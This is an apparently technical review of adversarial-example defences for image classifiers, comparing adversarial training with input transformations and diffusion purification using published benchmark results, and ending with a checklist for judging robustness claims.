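A white-box attacker who computes gradients through a retrained network automatically accounts for the defence, because the defence is in the weights. If the defence is instead a transformation applied to the input, such as compressing each image, the attacker may know every weight of the network and still be unaware of it. Many published comparisons test retraining against a fully informed attacker and transformations against a partly informed one, which makes the transformations look better than they are.

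### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tested both defences on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks classified correctly. Their transformation resizes each 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position on a 331 × 331 black canvas, which allows 12,528 versions of each picture. For retraining, they used a larger network with ensemble adversarial training, in which the network learns partly from single-step attacks made on other networks. The attackers in this test knew the networks' weights but did not know about the resizing.

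| Accuracy under attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 with resizing | Retrained network | Retrained network with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The results in this table seem to fit the rule of thumb. Retraining did better against FGSM, resizing did far better against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and combining them kept accuracy above 94% against every attack. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, by 2.7 percentage points for Inception-v3 and 0.8 for the retrained network.

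Xie and colleagues entered the combination in a 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to the defended networks. It came second among 107 entries with a score of 0.924, while the retrained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

### Why the minimum-norm scores mislead

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner continue until the label changes, so almost any network should have an accuracy near zero against them, however robust it is. To tell a robust network from a weak one, a tester has to report how large a perturbation the attack needed, or count the attack as a failure when the perturbation exceeds a stated budget. Xie and colleagues did neither, so their scores of 0.2% and 0.9% don't show that retraining failed.

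The same attacks make the transformation look more effective than it is. DeepFool stops about 2% beyond the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can put the image back on the correct side. In a further test, Xie and colleagues enlarged 500 images from 330 to 331 pixels a side, and Inception-v3's accuracy under DeepFool rose from 2.6% to 99.4%. Enlarging the images by one pixel a side can't have removed much of the perturbation. Against FGSM at ε = 10, the same enlargement raised accuracy only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

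The retrained network's FGSM scores should also be read with caution. Its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as ε went from 2 to 10, but a competent attacker can't do worse with a larger ε, because any image within two levels of the original is also within ten. FGSM's single long step probably missed adversarial images within the larger range, as it often does on networks trained with single-step attacks.

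Including BIM in the experiment could have tested this explanation. Without it, the effects of perturbation size and number of steps can't be separated, because the only single-step attack also made the largest perturbations. Xie and colleagues expected resizing to work against iterative attacks because these overfit to one network, whereas according to the rule of thumb the difference is due to size.

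### Attacks of equal length

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* comes closer to separating the two, because it compares four attacks at the same average perturbation size. It measures size as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, and its main comparison sets this ratio to 0.06. For a typical photograph, that is a root-mean-square change of about eight levels. The ratio is roughly thirty times the average that DeepFool needed to fool GoogLeNet in its original experiments, so the DeepFool perturbations in this comparison were no longer small.

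The study compared three transformations with ensemble adversarial training:

- **Cropping.** The defender takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarges them to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- **Total variance minimisation.** The defender keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them. The measure of smoothness is total variation, which in its simplest form adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If an attack turns a row of four pixels from 100, 100, 100, 100 into 108, 92, 108, 92, the total variation goes from 0 to 48, so the smoothest image tends to leave such a pattern out.
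- **Quilting.** The defender rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels taken from a database of a million clean patches. At each position, the program finds the ten patches closest to the attacked image and picks one at random. None of the resulting pixels come from the attacker, although the attacker can still influence which patches the program picks.

The transformation defences used ResNet-50 networks trained on images transformed in the same way. The attackers knew the weights of these networks but not the transformation, whereas they had full knowledge of the adversarially trained network.

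| Accuracy | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| BIM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

When the perturbations were equally long, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were no longer consistently easier to undo than FGSM. Cropping and quilting worked slightly better against FGSM, and only total variance minimisation worked better against the other attacks. Transformations therefore seem to do better against minimum-norm attacks mostly because those attacks have short perturbations and narrow margins. This supports the half of the rule about using transformations against small perturbations.

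The adversarially trained network classified 69.2% of the FGSM images correctly but only 5.1% of the BIM images, although the two attacks' perturbations were equally long. Its accuracy depended on whether the attack resembled the single-step attacks used in training. A defender who chose this training because BIM's perturbations are "large" would have had almost no protection against BIM.

According to the study, its attackers knew more about the retrained network than about the transformations. The networks also had different designs, and the retrained one was 11 to 15 points more accurate on clean images. These differences don't explain why the same network did so much better against FGSM than against BIM.

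### Retraining and filtering on digits

Xu and colleagues compared adversarial training with their one-bit filter, which turns every pixel black or white and needs no training, on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. The attackers didn't know about the filter. Against FGSM at ε = 0.3, which is very large by the rule of thumb, an ordinary network with the filter scored 93.03%, and a network trained on FGSM images at the same ε scored 92.38%. The filter did as well even though conditions should have been ideal for adversarial training, with the same attack and ε in training and testing.

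PGD training did better than the filter at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. At ε = 0.4, which is larger than the perturbations used in training, the PGD-trained network's accuracy dropped to 14.84%, while the ordinary network with the filter scored 87.60%. Putting the filter in front of the PGD-trained network gave 94.21%.

The filter still works at a perturbation of 0.4 because that is below its cutoff of 0.5, but it doesn't have this advantage on photographs. Xu and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows about the filter could defeat it if the perturbation budget were large enough. An image in which every pixel is close to 0.5 looks plain grey to a person, but the filter can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

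### Accuracy against budget

A fairer comparison gives every attack the same limits and lets the attacker account for the defence. Dong, Fu and colleagues did this for 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. They plotted accuracy against ε for each model and attack. They counted a DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner attack as successful at a given ε only if its perturbation was no larger than ε. If a defence hid or randomised the gradient, they adapted the white-box attacks to it.

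The table shows part of their CIFAR-10 results under L∞ attacks at ε = 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The last column gives the median size of the smallest successful DeepFool perturbation, converted here to pixel levels.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Median DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| JPEG | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.8 |
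| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 56.5% | 10.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% | 12.0 |

Under these conditions, retraining was the better defence against all three attacks, including DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack. The PGD-trained network classified 56.5% of the DeepFool images correctly, whereas Xie and colleagues had measured 0.2% for theirs. The main reason for the difference is the scoring, though PGD training is also stronger than ensemble adversarial training against white-box attacks. DeepFool still succeeds if its perturbation is allowed to be large enough, but on the PGD-trained network it typically needed a perturbation about thirteen times as large as on the undefended one. With JPEG, it needed one only slightly more than twice as large.

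JPEG also lost nearly 12 points of clean accuracy, more than either form of retraining. The retrained networks were larger than the one used with JPEG, which may explain some of the gap between the defences. Network size can't explain why JPEG helped so little under attack, because the same network scored zero without JPEG and only about 3% with it.

The ranking of the defences on the curves changes with the budget. TRADES was more accurate than PGD training at ε = 0.05, about 13 levels, but less accurate at ε = 0.15, about 38 levels. The number of attack steps could also change the ranking. Dong and colleagues found that PGD training with an L∞ limit improved robustness to L2 attacks, even though the training did not include them.

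On ImageNet, the network most robust to white-box attacks was again one trained on PGD images, with extra layers to remove noise, but its clean accuracy was only 64.3%, compared with 78.0% for Inception-v3 without a defence. Random resizing and padding kept clean accuracy at 77.0% but was less robust to white-box attacks.

### When the attacker knows about the transformation

Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the random resizing but not which version of the picture the network would receive. This attacker looked for perturbations that worked on 21 representative versions at once. The test used 500 pictures, so each figure could be off by a few points.

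| Accuracy with random resizing | Inception-v3, unaware attacker | Inception-v3, aware attacker | Retrained network, unaware attacker | Retrained network, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4% | 32.8% | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 81.3% | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 96.9% | 62.9% | 98.8% | 86.1% |

Against FGSM, the transformation no longer helped Inception-v3, since the network had scored 33.0% without it. The defence seems to have worked better against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but these attacks stop once they fool the versions available to them. A larger perturbation might well have fooled the remaining versions too. As with the near-zero scores earlier, we would need to know how accuracy changes with the size of the perturbation.

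*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* argued that a good transformation should be random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker can't easily follow the gradient through it. Total variance minimisation and quilting meet this standard, unlike median filtering. But adversarial images still exist when the gradient is hard to compute. Dong and colleagues include several such defences but describe them as already broken, citing earlier work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. In *Keep It Real*, JPEG's protection almost disappeared once the attackers accounted for the compression.

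An attacker can sometimes defeat a transformation without knowing about it, by submitting images to the finished system and using its output probabilities, which reflect both the transformation and the network. Dong and colleagues tested such attacks with up to 20,000 trial images for each picture. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the NES attack reduced accuracy with the JPEG defence to 2.1%, and NATTACK reduced it to zero. The PGD-trained network kept 65.5% and 48.6% accuracy against them, respectively. Grey-box results are therefore weak evidence that a transformation will protect a system that attackers can query freely.

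Randomness helps against such attackers because it makes the answers noisy, but testing only with NES can greatly overestimate how much it helps. A network that adds random noise to its own layers and averages the predictions kept 79.7% under NES, but only 48.6% under NATTACK and 23.5% under white-box BIM adapted to the noise.

A retrained network has no hidden step for an attacker to discover, but better attacks can still lower its accuracy, as AutoAttack did for SSAT in the previous section. Such losses are serious, but smaller than the collapse in accuracy of the JPEG defence.

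### Purification with diffusion models

The most actively studied form of input transformation today is purification with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. A purifier adds random noise to the incoming image, then uses the generator to remove that noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

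The added noise alone doesn't mask the perturbation. In the linear cat-and-dog example, FGSM at ε = 8/255 lowered the classifier's score by 0.96. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 levels at each pixel, six times the size of the attack, would change the score by only about 0.11, because most of the random changes cancel out. The generator has to remove the attacker's pattern by drawing a natural-looking image without it.

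According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response and more often smooth the perturbation or redirect its effect. The study also explains why some standard adaptive attacks work on JPEG but not on diffusion purifiers. JPEG and blurring leave most of an image unchanged, so an attacker can largely treat them as if they did nothing. A diffusion purifier changes even a clean image considerably, so this approximation is inaccurate.

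The first results for diffusion purifiers looked excellent, partly because early testers only approximated the gradient. Computing it exactly through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the full gradient and averaged over the purifier's random noise. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffPure, a leading purifier, had 81.45% accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients but 46.84% under theirs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computed exact gradients and found that DiffPure and another purifier, GDMP, did worse than their developers had claimed.

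*ADBM* (2024) measured almost the same robust accuracy for DiffPure, 45.83%, and a clean accuracy of 90.49%. Adding more noise before purification steadily raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, the same trade-off as with stronger JPEG compression.

DiffPure's robust accuracy is close to the 48.3% that Dong and colleagues measured under BIM for ordinary PGD training, and its clean accuracy is about three points higher. The networks and attacks differ, so this is only a rough comparison. It still suggests that diffusion purification improves on JPEG, whose accuracy fell to about 3% under adapted attacks. But purification is slow, because with 100 denoising steps the defender has to run the generator about 100 times before classifying each image.

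Which defence looks stronger can depend on the attack used to test it. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD averaged over the purifier's randomness. The fair approach is to run both attacks and judge each defence by its worse result, since an attacker can choose either one.

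Recent studies don't always do this. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that averaged PGD is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that DiffPure and a new purifier, EditorClean, restored much of the accuracy lost to AutoAttack, but its attackers did not compute gradients through the purifier. The result is therefore evidence only about attackers who don't know about the defence.

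Diffusion models now help with retraining as well. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used them to generate up to 50 million extra training images for CIFAR-10, and also trained the classifier using features the diffusion model had learned. Adding those features improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Used this way, the diffusion model increases the compute needed for training but doesn't slow down classification.

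### The leaderboards

RobustBench remains the main public ranking, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Its settings are fixed, so developers can't make their defence look better by choosing a weak attack.

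RobustBench's organisers exclude models whose robustness a standard attack is likely to measure wrongly, such as those with zero input gradients, because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and differ for each defence. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so this rule excludes a network that rounds its input. The dominance of adversarial training on RobustBench is therefore partly a result of the entry rules, and isn't independent evidence that it beats transformation. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, and aim to list the lowest robust accuracy known for each model.

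*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with the best undefended classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the share of inputs that would have to be adversarial for the robust model to be more accurate overall, calculated with the formula from the first section and assuming that the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong.

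| Category | Clean | AutoAttack | Best undefended, clean | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 32% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 16% |

Retrained networks now keep 75.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, up from 45.8% for the first PGD-trained network in 2017, which was tested against a weaker attack. The ImageNet result is for a budget of four levels, a quarter of the 16 that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016.

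Developers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without saying what an undefended model would achieve. Bunzel found that on CIFAR-10 under L∞, the 98 robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. The second figure is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy, although for many designs Bunzel had to use a related network for the comparison.

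The newest model in Bunzel's July 2026 analysis dates from 2024, so RobustBench may not include the best current methods.

### A checklist for judging a claimed defence

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) draws three requirements from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues: adaptive attacks, attacks of several kinds, and a check that each attack has converged. These requirements and the results above suggest the following checks.

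1. Find out which norm limits the attack and on what scale. An ε of 0.5 is a modest L2 budget on CIFAR-10, but under L∞ it would let an attacker turn any image grey. A defence trained for one norm should also face an attack in another.

2. Look for a stated budget, even if the attack is DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. If the report gives only a success rate for these attacks, ask for the median distance, or for a recount in which perturbations over the budget are failures.

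3. Ask what the attacker knew. The attacked images should come from an attack on the complete system, including any compression, purification or random step. Dong and colleagues fault an earlier benchmark, DeepSec, for testing defences with images made to fool undefended networks. If the defence is random, the attacker should average over the randomness. If outsiders can query the system, the tests should include attacks that rely on queries.

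4. Check the number of steps, the step size and the variety of attacks. Doubling the steps should make little difference to accuracy. Results from several attacks should be combined image by image, not averaged. If one attack fools half the images and another fools the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can use both will always succeed. The number of test images matters as well, since with 100 images a measured accuracy of 50% could be wrong by about ten points in either direction.

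5. Compare clean accuracy with that of a good undefended network, preferably of the same design. For a purifier, also compare the time it takes to classify an image.

6. Ask for accuracy at every ε from zero up to the point where it reaches zero. The curve should never rise, because a larger budget includes every smaller one. If accuracy stays high at budgets large enough to erase the picture, the attack is at fault. If the curves of two defences cross, choose between them at the budget you expect a real attacker to have.
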